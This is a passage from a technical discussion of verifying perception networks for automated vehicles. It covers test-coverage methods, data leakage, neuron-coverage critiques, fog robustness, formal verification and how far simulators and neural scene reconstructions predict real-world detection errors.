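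With so many separate tests, chance also affects which ones a detector passes. A detector that misses 1% of signs in every combination would fail about 770 of the 1,728 tests, although it is much better than required. One that misses exactly 5% in every combination would still pass about 84.

Each additional feature multiplies the number of combinations and images needed. Two more features with four values each, such as road type and sign height, would bring the total to 27,648 combinations and 1.6 million images.

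### Pairwise selection

Testers of conventional software can avoid this growth by selecting tests so that every pair of values from two different features occurs in at least one test. The stop-sign table contains 183 such pairs. Each image has a value for all six features, so it covers 15 pairs. At least 16 combinations are necessary, because rain and fog alone form 16 pairs and each combination covers only one of them. About 20 combinations are enough to cover all 183 pairs. With 59 images for each of 20 combinations, the test set shrinks from 101,952 images to 1,180. The two extra features would add only a few combinations.

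Pairwise selection finds failures that one or two conditions cause, but it can miss those that require three or more. For example, a detector may fail only when a sign is partly hidden in fog and low light. The values of fog, obscuration and light form 36 triples, and 20 combinations can include at most 20 of them. Across the whole table, 20 combinations can cover at most 400 of the 847 triples. A selection that covers every triple needs 64 combinations, or 3,776 images at 59 per combination, and it can still miss failures that require four conditions.

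A test set can also have a high pairwise score but lack a condition of use. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) measured pairwise coverage for a network that marks railway track and other objects in images from trains and trams. The test images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The weather labels included sunny, rainy and cloudy, but none of the images showed fog. Adding artificial fog to the 1,000 test images reduced the network's average pixel overlap score from 57.68% to 43.87%. Sahu and Carlan also note that a single image is enough to cover a pair, so a high pairwise score does not mean there are enough images to measure performance.

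Wiesbrock (*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, 2026) objects that combinatorial selection of test cases ignores how often each condition occurs. In the paper's example, a classifier for cats and dogs has a measured accuracy of 94% or 86%, depending on which animal dominates the test set, and 90.7% when the test set matches the proportions of cats and dogs in Germany. A pairwise test set has the same problem, because it may contain a very rare combination as often as a common one.

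Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the description of the ODD. Engineers state how often each value of a feature occurs and how the features depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probability of every combination. Treating dependent features as independent would give wrong probabilities. For example, if fog and glare from a low sun each occurred in 5% of encounters, multiplying the two would suggest that they occur together in 0.25%, but the true figure would be much lower because dense fog hides the sun. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on obstacle detection for driverless trains.

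His objection is decisive if testers want to estimate the miss rate in service. It matters less if they want to find faults, because a combination that makes the detector fail is worth knowing about even if it is rare. A test programme can include both a pairwise set for finding faults and a representative sample for estimating the miss rate.

### Hard cases in the verification data

AMLAS calls for balanced development data but allows unbalanced verification data. A network tends to learn a class badly if the training data contain few examples of it. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues therefore merge rare wildlife warning signs into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. Test images do not change the network, so the number of images of a condition affects only how precisely testers can measure the miss rate in that condition.

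It makes sense to use more images of conditions in which failures are likely. Suppose 1% of encounters are in fog and the detector misses 15% of signs there. A test set of 1,000 images in natural proportions has about 10 fog images, and there is a 20% chance that the detector finds the sign in all of them. With 300 fog images, the detector would miss about 45 signs, enough for testers to see the weakness clearly and examine what the missed signs have in common. Paterson and colleagues recommend choosing such cases with "an adversarial mindset", provided that the cases are realistic.

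### Near copies of the training images

Even difficult test images are weak evidence if the detector was trained on near copies of them. This problem is called data leakage. Suppose a detector finds 99% of the signs it saw in training and 90% of new ones. If 60% of the test images show signs from the training data, the measured recall is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 90% = 95.4%. The detector would then meet a 95% recall requirement in the test but find only 90% of the signs on new roads.

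A random split of video frames makes leakage almost certain. If developers put 20% of the frames in the test set, 96% of those test frames have at least one neighbouring frame, which is a near copy, in the training data. Keeping all the frames of one encounter in the same set helps, but the same car may pass the same sign the next day, and the two encounters may land in different sets. Developers can prevent this by dividing the data by place, as the SMIRK team divided theirs by human figure.

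Two practices in the stop-sign example could also cause leakage. The testers create some difficult images by altering existing ones, and if they add fog to a training image, the resulting test image is still a near copy of it. The developers start from a network used earlier in an autonomous truck. If that network was trained on some of the images in the verification set, the test would not be independent, even if the current developers never had access to the set. The safety case therefore needs a record of where the reused network's training images came from.

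### Neuron coverage

Some researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the network, without a list of conditions. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which calculates one number from the outputs of other neurons. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting how many neurons a test set activates, meaning that their output exceeds a chosen threshold:

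neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test input ÷ all neurons

Pei and colleagues measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. In their illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so coverage is 0.625. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that a set of tests executes. Code coverage is useless for most neural networks because nearly every input runs the same code. In most of the systems they tested, one random input executed all of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

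Their program, DeepXplore, creates new test images in the following way:

1. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an image to which they all assign the same class.
2. It picks one of the networks at random, and a neuron that no test has yet activated.
3. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would lower the chosen network's confidence in the original class, keep the other networks confident, and raise the output of the neuron.
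4. It changes the image slightly in that direction, within limits that keep it plausible. For example, it may only make the whole image lighter or darker, or add small black rectangles that resemble dirt on the lens.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the networks disagree, saves the image, and continues with another image until coverage reaches a target.

Comparing the outputs of several networks can reveal errors without labels, because if two networks assign different classes to an image, at least one is likely to be wrong. The comparison does not reveal errors that all the networks share.

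Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks with 132,057 neurons in total. On a laptop, their program took no more than one second on average to find an input that caused an error. In one case, darkening an image of a road made a steering network turn right, towards a guardrail, instead of left. The generated images had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones.

These results show that the search finds errors, but not that neuron coverage helps, because the program looks for disagreement directly. An example in the same paper suggests why coverage may not help. A network might mistake a clown for a car because its "nose" and "red" neurons are active together. An ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron and a red car activates the "red" neuron, so these two images would cover both neurons without testing the combination that causes the error.

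Later experiments were unfavourable to neuron coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, replicated a study by Yan and colleagues. They confirmed that generating tests to raise coverage was less effective than changing images directly to cause errors, both for finding defects and for making networks more robust through retraining. However, retraining on the directly changed images did not repair the defects that the coverage method had found, so the two methods may find different kinds of error. *D-Score* (2023) summarises other evaluations in which higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural images.

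In an extreme example, Sahu and Carlan altered traffic-sign images until every monitored pair of neurons had shown all its patterns of activity. The classifier missed 3.33% of stop signs in the original images and 98.33% in the altered ones. They do not report whether people could still recognise the altered signs. If people could not, the result has little bearing on safety.

### What researchers have proposed instead

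*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes newer measures such as DeepCT, which applies the idea of pairwise selection to count combinations of neurons in the same layer, and TensorFuzz, which counts clusters of similar outputs. Counting combinations would deal with the clown example, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the network.

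Other measures compare the test images with the training data. Surprise coverage calculates how far the network's internal response to a test image is from its responses to training images, and checks that the test set includes a range of distances. This can help testers find images unlike those in the training data, but distance alone does not show whether such an image could occur on the road.

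Input domain coverage uses a second network to compress images into a small set of learned features, then counts which combinations of those features the test images include. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, cite evidence that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. Because the features are learned from data instead of listed by an engineer, they may include differences that nobody thought to write down, but they cannot include a condition that is absent from the data.

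Kim and colleagues mainly criticise NeuraL Coverage (NLC), a leading measure from 2023 that uses the spread of the neurons' outputs. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the test set still contains the first two. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any image that lowers the score. The score then depends on the order in which images are added, because a tester who starts with +5 and −5 ends with 62.5, while one who starts with +10 and −10 ends with 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to judge when they have done enough.

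DeepXplore tested fifteen networks that classified images or files or chose a steering angle, but no object detectors, which draw bounding boxes. A street image may contain a stop sign, several cars and a row of trees, all of which activate neurons, so neuron coverage would rise even if a detector missed the sign. A safety case that cites neuron coverage would need evidence that it predicts how often the detector misses the objects in the requirement.

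### Searching for weak slices

Testers can also start from the detector's errors and look for subsets of the test data on which it performs poorly. Gauerhof and colleagues grouped their results by the pedestrian's height and by how much of the pedestrian was hidden. The table gives the log-average miss rate for three ranges of pedestrian height in the image.

| Height in pixels | Unobscured | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
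|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% |
| 100–200 | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% |
| 400–600 | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% |

The detector was weak on small pedestrians, and it also did worse on the very largest than on medium-sized ones. A tester who assumed that nearer pedestrians are always easier to detect might not have checked the largest ones.

Software can score thousands of slices and list the worst, but some will look bad by chance. Suppose a detector misses 2% of signs under all conditions, and a tester runs it on 100 images for each of the 183 pairs of values in the stop-sign table. About three of the pairs will show a miss rate of 6% or more by chance alone. The tester should therefore check the suspicious slices on new images before reporting a weakness or retraining the detector.

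### Adding fog and blur by degrees

Testers can measure how much fog a detector tolerates by adding fog to an image in small steps until the detector fails. A label such as "fog: medium" does not give this limit. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, recommend disturbances that are meaningful in the detector's environment. For a car, they consider changes in weather more meaningful than changes in image contrast.

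Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe a tool for such tests. It adds haze by mixing every pixel with the colour of the fog:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single colour. The tool can also blur the image or alter its contrast. To find the level at which a network fails, the tool tests the midpoint of the range and keeps the half where the network's answer changes from correct to wrong. Nine of these steps narrow the level to within 0.002.

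Paterson, Wu and colleagues applied the tool to six networks that classify German speed-limit signs. The network that was most accurate on clear images (98.8%) also did better than the second most accurate (98.4%) in light and moderate haze, but the second did better above a haze level of about 0.7 and when the contrast changed. Developers who choose a network by its score on clear images may therefore choose the wrong one for a foggy region. Both networks assigned a completely blank image to one class of sign, which is why that class seemed almost unaffected by haze.

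The AMLAS stop-sign example uses this method for fog. In an illustrative graph, the detector's mAP falls below the required 0.90 when the fog level ε exceeds 0.5. Paterson and colleagues argue that the detector meets the robustness requirement if the fog in normal operation stays below that level.

To use this argument, engineers have to convert ε into visibility in real fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. At a distance d in fog with visibility V, the haze level is about 1 − 0.05^(d/V). For a sign 80 metres away, a level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility drops to 100 metres, the level at 80 metres is 0.91, and it does not fall to 0.5 until the car is 23 metres from the sign. A detector with a limit of 0.5 could therefore be adequate in light fog but detect the sign dangerously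 late in thick fog. The formula in DeepCert also applies the same haze to the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

### What formal verification adds

The step-by-step search assumes that once a network fails, it also fails at every higher level of haze, but one of the networks in *DeepCert* did not. It classified an image of a truck correctly up to a haze level of at least 0.05, mistook the truck for a car at 0.0723, classified it correctly again at 0.18, and mistook it for a bird at 0.365. The search reported only the failure at 0.365.

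Formal verification found the earlier failure because it covers every haze level in a range. A program translates the network and the haze formula into mathematical constraints, then looks for any level at which a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If it proves there is none, the network is correct for that image throughout the range. On the 30 speed-limit signs that Paterson, Wu and colleagues checked, the search and formal verification gave the same limits. Testing the truck image at steps of 0.05 would also have exposed the earlier failure, at 0.10, but would not have guaranteed correct results between the steps.

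The proofs are practical only for small networks. Many neurons output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The verification program may have to consider both cases for every neuron whose input could have either sign. Twenty such neurons give about a million combinations, and each additional one doubles the number. Verification programs can rule out many combinations early, but the number left to check still grows exponentially in the worst case. Sahu and Carlan put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, while networks for safety-critical tasks commonly have millions of neurons and parameters. In the traffic-sign study, the two networks that underwent formal verification were only 81.6% and 84.7% accurate.

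Proofs are harder for object detectors because they have to cover the position of the box as well as the class. Paterson and colleagues cite a method for proving that small changes to an image will not make a detector miss an object. Such a proof applies only to the images examined and to disturbances that match its formula. It would not cover a new stop sign, or fog that the formula does not describe accurately.

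### Requirements based on what people can see

Any detector will fail if enough fog or noise is added to the image, so testers need to decide how much it should withstand. Sahu and Carlan consider new test images effective if they lower the network's score. Random noise was very effective by that standard, reducing their railway network's score from about 58% to below 5%. But an image in which nobody could find the track would also lower the score, without revealing a fault that developers could fix.

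One way to set the limit is by comparison with human vision. Paterson and colleagues want their detector to be at least as good at spotting stop signs in fog as a highly competent human driver. Their proposed test compares the detector only with its mAP requirement, so it cannot show this. Testers would also have to show the images to people, for about as much time as a driver has to look, and record how many signs they find at each level of haze.

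For instance, people might find 98% of the signs at a haze level of 0.5, 95% at 0.7 and 60% at 0.85. The developers could then require the detector to find at least 95% at every level up to 0.7. A detector that finds fewer than 95% of the signs at 0.5 would fail, even if the engineers expected no fog thicker than that in normal operation. Above 0.7, misses would not count against the detector, but the vehicle would still have to respond safely to the poor visibility.

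This makes the requirement independent of any particular formula for fog, because people and the detector are tested on the same images. But meeting the requirement doesn't ensure that the detector is safe enough. Drivers slow down in fog, which gives them more time to find a sign, and a car that keeps its speed needs to detect the sign from farther away. People also overlook pedestrians in dark clothing at night, and a vehicle that only matches human performance will hit some of those pedestrians. Human performance can be a reasonable minimum, but the required detection distance and miss rate must still come from the vehicle's hazard analysis.

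### Conditions that nobody has listed

No list of conditions is complete, but testers can estimate how much it leaves out. The Good–Turing estimate, which comes from wartime codebreaking, uses the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ number of encounters

Suppose a team records 10,000 encounters with stop signs and sorts them into kinds, such as "sticker on the sign" or "sign behind a parked lorry". If 30 kinds occur only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3%. A car that passes 50 stop signs a day would then meet a new kind about once a week.

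Of the 10,000 encounters in the record, 30 are the only one of their kind. If any one of these were removed, its kind would not appear among the other 9,999. The next encounter on the road should therefore have about a 0.3% chance of being of a kind not yet in the record.

Whether 0.3% is acceptable depends on the limit set for the detector's overall miss rate. If the detector missed half of the signs of new kinds, those misses would add 0.15 percentage points to that rate. That is small compared with a limit of 5%, but it is 15 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

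The estimate assumes that the recorded encounters are independent and come from the same conditions as encounters in service. Recordings from one summer give no information about new kinds that appear in winter. Repeated routes can also make the estimate too low. If a car passes the same signs every day for a month, it records every unusual sign about 30 times, so no kind occurs only once and the estimate is zero.

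The result also depends on how finely the team divides encounters into kinds. If it records only the weather, it will soon have seen every kind several times, and the estimate will approach zero. If it also records damage, stickers and the background, many more kinds will occur only once, and the estimate will be higher. Neither estimate is wrong, but the team would need the second to see that the detector will soon meet a sign with a kind of damage that no test has included.

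## Whether a simulator can stand in for the real camera and road

A simulator lets testers send a child running in front of a fast car, in any weather, as often as they like. The results are evidence about real roads only if the detector makes the same errors on simulated images as on images from the vehicle's camera. SMIRK's developers avoided this problem by defining the simulator as the place where the system would be used. Developers of a vehicle for real roads have to compare the two sets of errors. If the detector misses more pedestrians in simulation than in reality, they waste time on faults that do not exist, and if it misses fewer, the safety case overstates how safe the vehicle is.

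### What a simulator can get wrong

A simulated scene may contain the wrong objects or put the right ones in the wrong places. Hand-written rules for placing traffic tend to produce streets tidier than real ones. *SceneGen* (2021) calls this error a content gap. It trained lidar detectors on 250,000 simulated scenes from each of several placement methods and tested them on real scans. All the scenes used the same sensor simulation, so differences in the results came from where the methods had put the cars and pedestrians.

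A simulator can also model light and materials incorrectly. A real stop sign has a coating that reflects headlights back towards the car, so a simulator that renders the sign as ordinary paint makes it look too dark at night.

The sensor model then has to turn the simulated light into pixels as the real camera would, with the same lens distortion, blur and noise. Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests pivotal because sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. For example, the effect of low sun on a wet lens depends on both the scene and the camera.

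Simulated motion also matters because it determines which images the detector receives. If the simulated car brakes more sharply than the real one, or the pedestrian runs with a different gait, the sequence of images changes. Some simulators also produce different results from identical inputs.

Testers who know which of these errors their simulator has can choose the right remedy. For example, if a simulated street lacks the dustbins found on the real one, a better lens model will not correct that.

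### Images that look real

People are poor judges of whether a simulated image is good enough for testing a detector. A neural network calculates its output from all the pixels, including faint noise and slight differences in edge sharpness that people ignore, so a tiny change can move a detection across the confidence threshold. For example, a real image and a simulated one may look identical, but a pedestrian could have a confidence of 0.46 in the real image and 0.44 in the simulated one. With its threshold of 0.448, SMIRK would accept only the detection in the real image.

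An image can look artificial and still be useful. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, point out that a detector may perform the same on two images that have the same content but different pixels. They therefore recommend judging a simulator by the results of the detector it will be used to test.

### The same scenarios in two simulators

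Two accurate simulators would give the same result for the same scenario. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) checked this by running PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Pro-SiVIC is also the simulator used for SMIRK. One of the researchers worked for the company that sells Pro-SiVIC.

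The PreScan and Pro-SiVIC scenes were made as alike as possible. In both, a car drove along a straight road and one pedestrian crossed from the right, with no buildings and no shadow from the pedestrian. But the pedestrian was a man in PreScan and a woman in Pro-SiVIC, with different clothes and running style, and the Pro-SiVIC scene had mountains on the horizon.

A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to bring the two dangerously close. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, and Borg and colleagues repeated each set in the other simulator. They counted a scenario as unsafe if it involved a collision or near-collision and PeVi had not detected the pedestrian.

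| | Found in PreScan, repeated in Pro-SiVIC | Found in Pro-SiVIC, repeated in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe at first | 229 | 236 |
| Still unsafe when repeated | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| Still close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| No longer dangerously close | 106 | 24 |
| Safe at first, unsafe when repeated | 38 | 0 |

The verdict changed in 189 of the 400 PreScan scenarios (47%), but in only 24 of the Pro-SiVIC ones. Motion explains much of the difference. In 106 of the 229 unsafe PreScan scenarios, the car and the pedestrian were no longer close in Pro-SiVIC, although the starting values were the same. Motion does not explain all of it, because PeVi's detections also differed in 83 of the 275 PreScan scenarios where the car and the pedestrian came dangerously close in both simulators. Borg and colleagues suggest the pedestrian's movement, the simulated sensors or PeVi's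 own software as possible causes.

Developers would also have looked for different faults depending on which simulator they used. In PreScan, the failures were mostly at car speeds above 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed best predicted failure. The only finding consistent across the two simulators was that PeVi failed in every scenario at 72 km/h or more.

The search had selected scenarios that turned out badly in one simulator, so the 34% figure is not a general rate of agreement between simulators. Such a search tends to pick out that simulator's peculiarities along with the real weaknesses of the system under test. Nobody repeated the scenarios on a road, so the study can't show which simulator was closer to reality.

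*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and placing more trust in the results when they match. This filters out errors peculiar to one simulator, but not errors that both share. For example, if both simulate only a clean lens, neither will reveal that a detector performs poorly when the lens is dirty.

### Different results from identical runs

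Even a single simulator may give different results when a test is repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) repeated tests in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with the same starting conditions and sequence of events, and the results varied significantly. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of CARLA scenarios were potentially "flaky", meaning they could pass on one run and fail on the next. The share depends on the set-up. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of its own simulated tests were flaky.

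*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency as reasons why the same simulator test can give different results. With concurrency, several parts of a program run at once and may finish in a different order each time. The vehicle's own software can also make results differ. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator called SVL and could not fully reproduce many of the failures, mainly because Apollo does not behave the same way each time. The simulator also became slower and less responsive as the number of tests grew.

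Testers can narrow down why detections differ between runs by moving the car along the same fixed path twice and saving the images. If the images differ, the cause is in the simulator. If the images are identical but the detections differ, the cause is in the detector's software or the computer.

One run per scenario is too few where results vary. If a vehicle fails a scenario in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and testers need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The 2022 study discarded cases whose results varied between runs, which was reasonable because it was building a data set for selecting tests. In a safety case, discarding them could remove the scenarios in which the vehicle is close to failing. Reporting how often the vehicle failed each scenario is better.

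### Judging a camera model by a detector's results

Elmquist and colleagues compared a simulator with reality using a small-scale automated vehicle that detects red and green cones. They recorded images with the vehicle's camera in a laboratory and generated simulated images with Chrono::Sensor, a simulator from their own research group. They set the simulated camera's resolution, field of view and lens distortion to match the real one's.

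Exact pairs of real and simulated images are difficult to produce, so their method matches cones that appear in similar surroundings:

1. It takes a cone and the labelled boxes in the patch of image around it.
2. It finds all the real and simulated cones whose surrounding boxes overlap closely enough with these.
3. It compares the detector's overlap scores on the two groups, using a measure called the Wasserstein distance.
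4. It repeats this for every cone that has a match and averages the results.

When two groups of scores are the same size, the Wasserstein distance between them is the average absolute difference between the scores once each group is sorted. If the detector's overlap scores are 0, 0.8 and 0.9 on three real cones and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on three simulated ones, the differences are 0.7, 0 and 0, and the distance is 0.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.23. Elmquist and colleagues also compare real images with other real images to find out how large a difference arises without any simulator.

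The comparison also produces a list of cones without a match, which is useful because the comparison provides no evidence about those cones. However, a single average distance is hard to interpret for safety. If the detector misses 5% of the real cones but finds their simulated counterparts with a score of 0.8, and the other scores are the same, the distance is 0.04. It is also 0.04 if the detector finds every cone but scores each real one 0.04 lower, which would hardly matter. Testers therefore need to report the misses separately.

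In *Instance Performance Difference*, Chen and Negrut (2024) later compared matched pairs of individual rocks in images of lunar terrain. They used the results to choose the most realistic of several methods for producing synthetic images.

In the steering experiment by Stocco and colleagues, image tests and driving tests agreed less often on the small physical car than in simulation. Simulation therefore overstated how well one kind of test could replace the other.

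### Recorded drives rebuilt as simulations

Newer platforms reconstruct a street from a recorded drive instead of relying on a model built by hand. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that learns from many photographs the colour and density of every point in a scene. It can then calculate what a camera would record from a new position. Gaussian splatting also produces new views, but it represents the scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs, which a computer can draw quickly.

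With these methods, developers can compare a detector's results on a photograph and on a rendered image of exactly the same view. They leave some photographs out of the reconstruction, render those views and run the detector on both versions. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for 111 scenes from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, with images rendered by a NeRF system called NeuRAD. The three detectors tested estimate each object's position in three dimensions from camera images, and all were trained only on real data.

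| Detector | mAP on real images | mAP on rendered images | Relative loss | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |

Detection agreement is the average of two scores, one for the detections on rendered images with the detections on real images taken as the true boxes, and one for the reverse. Identical detections would give 100. Most of the disagreement came from missed and false detections, while the size and orientation of correctly detected objects changed less.

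PETR and BEVFormer scored almost the same on real images, but PETR's score dropped twice as much as BEVFormer's on rendered images. A simulator that is adequate for one detector can therefore be inadequate for another, so developers who replace a detector have to repeat the comparison between real and rendered images.

Several of the researchers had also developed NeuRAD, so they had no interest in making its images look bad, although a large gap did strengthen the case for their proposed remedy of training the detectors further on rendered images. This training made the simulator a better predictor of PETR's performance on real images, but it also made that performance worse. PETR's score rose from 20.2 to 29.3 on rendered images and fell from 38.6 to 35.1 on real ones. Developers who use this remedy have to use the retrained detector in the vehicle and test it again on real images.

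The 111 scenes were also favourable. Lindström and colleagues left out night scenes and heavy rain because no neural rendering method for driving could reproduce lens flare and water spray. NeuRAD models every moving object as rigid, which is more accurate for cars than for pedestrians.

The rendered views lay between recorded ones along the original car's path. In a driving test, the simulated car may leave that path, and the simulator then has to render views that no camera recorded. When Lindström and colleagues moved the viewpoint 2 metres sideways, less than a lane change, BEVFormer's agreement fell from 77.4 to 59.5 and PETR's from 71.3 to 53.8. They had already made both detectors more robust to rendered images. Rendering errors may not explain the whole drop, because objects can also be harder to detect from the new position, and nobody can separate the two causes without real images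 from there.

Of the image-quality measures tested, LPIPS and FID best predicted detection agreement. Both compare features calculated by a neural network rather than individual pixels. FID does not need a matching real image, so developers can use it as a warning sign for shifted views, but not to determine whether the detector misses a particular pedestrian.

Other developers have been more positive about their own systems. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared a model's results on real and rendered views and concluded that the rendered images were good enough for evaluating path planning. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) went further and compared complete drives. They recorded a 450-metre residential street in Munich with a full-size Volkswagen Passat and rebuilt it in CARLA. A network that steers from camera images then drove the street three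 times each in reality, with CARLA's ordinary images and with images from Gaussian splatting.

| | Real street | Ordinary CARLA images | Gaussian splatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 20–23% | 100% |
| Positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | not reported | 67% |

With ordinary CARLA images, a tester would have rejected a network that drove the real street without difficulty. With Gaussian splatting, the tester would have correctly accepted it, but the car was outside its driving corridor for two-thirds of the drive, by about half a metre on average. That error could change the result in a narrower street. Three runs without a failure are also weak evidence, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 63%. The network steers but does not detect objects, and the reconstructed street contains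 parked cars but no moving traffic.

Reconstruction also makes it harder to vary the conditions. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) notes that NeRFs have difficulty with changing weather, changing light and objects that pass through the scene. According to *DecoupleGS* (2026), many systems build the recorded lighting into the reconstruction, so it is hard to render a street recorded at noon as it would look at dusk.

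### Scenes from video generators

Learned video generators can create scenes that no car has recorded. Many of them start from a road layout and boxes that show where each vehicle and pedestrian should be. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared six such generators from several research groups, which makes it more independent than a developer's test of a single product. The study measured the nuScenes Detection Score of a detector trained on real data. This score combines mAP with errors in position, size and other properties.

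The detector scored between 22.0% and 33.2%, against a reference value of 44.7% that Liang and colleagues call the empirical maximum. Its score was about a quarter below the reference with the best generator and about half below with the worst. Scores for following objects from frame to frame fell even further short, ranging from 6.9% to 15.3% against a reference of 36.3%.

Ten people also rated the videos and gave OpenDWM the highest mark for realism, though only 2.76 out of 10. The detector scored lowest on OpenDWM's videos, but part of that low score may be due to errors in the videos. If a generator fails to draw a pedestrian where the list of boxes puts one, the tester counts a miss even though there was no pedestrian to detect.

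Developers often cite human ratings as evidence of a newer generator's quality. For *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), fifteen experts compared videos of 60 driving scenarios and rated it clearly above three of its four competitors. OpenDWM's result shows why such ratings cannot replace running the detector.

Another common kind of evidence comes from training detectors on simulated images. *NeuralSRender* (2026) uses a video generator to make CARLA scenes look more realistic. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, a detector trained on the improved images reached an mAP of 40.6% on real photographs, compared with 35.1% for one trained on the original CARLA images. This is good evidence that the improved images are better for training. But a tester needs to know whether a detector trained on real data would make the same errors on these images as on the road, and this result does not show that.

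### A limit on the real miss rate

Testers can use paired scenes to turn a simulated miss rate into a limit on the real one. They record a number of real encounters, recreate each in the simulator, and run the same detector on both versions with the same software and computer. The argument then has three steps:

1. Every scene that the detector misses in reality is either a scene it also misses in simulation or one it detects there.
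2. The share of scenes it misses in both cannot be larger than the simulated miss rate.
3. Therefore, real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + rate of scenes missed in reality but detected in simulation.

Suppose the detector misses 1% of signs in simulation, over enough encounters that the tester can treat this rate as known. In 500 independent pairs, it misses 10 signs in reality that it detects in simulation, which is 2%, with a 95% upper limit of about 3.4%. The real miss rate is then at most about 4.4%, which satisfies a requirement to detect 95% of signs.

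If the simulated rate is also uncertain, the tester can split the permitted 5% chance of error between the two estimates. With 1,000 misses in 100,000 independent simulated encounters, the limits become about 1.06% and 3.65%, which add up to about 4.7%.

The formula leaves out scenes that the detector misses only in simulation. Comparing overall miss rates would include them, but would let them offset the scenes missed only in reality. If there are 10 of each, the two rates are equal even though the detector's results differ in 20 scenes, and these differences may no longer cancel out on roads with a different mix of conditions.

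The limit holds only for conditions like those of the pairs. If all 500 pairs come from daylight, they provide no evidence about disagreements at night. If the detector misses 2% of day scenes and 20% of night scenes on the real road but not in the simulator, and 30% of driving is at night, the overall rate would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%, well above the limit of 3.4%.

The simulator also adds almost nothing in the conditions of the pairs, because the real half of the pairs already tests the detector there. If the detector missed 10 to 15 of the 500 real signs, the ordinary statistical formula would give an upper limit of about 3.4% to 4.6% on its miss rate without any simulation. The simulator is useful when testers simulate variations of those conditions, such as new positions for the same kinds of sign, and have good reason to think that disagreements between simulated and real results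 are no more common there.

This argument also cannot support a very low miss rate without many real encounters. Even if the simulator and reality agreed in all 500 pairs, the upper limit on the disagreement rate would be 0.6%. To bring the limit below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 pairs, which is as many real encounters as they would need without a simulator.

A statistical method can make better use of the pairs when the aim is to estimate an average. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a study led by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, start with the average of the real results and correct it with the simulated ones. If the simulated versions of the paired scenes happen to be harder than simulated scenes in general, the method adjusts the real average accordingly. With n pairs, k additional simulated scenes and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results,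 the variance of the estimate is multiplied by

1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)

With 500 pairs and 50,000 additional simulated scenes, the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,365 real scenes if the correlation is 0.8, but only about 550 if it is 0.3.

Rare misses limit the gain. If a detector misses 3% of signs in reality and 1% in simulation, the correlation cannot exceed 0.57, even if it also misses in reality every sign it misses in simulation. The 500 pairs would then be equivalent to at most about 740 real scenes. The method also requires the additional scenes to come from the same mix of conditions as the pairs.

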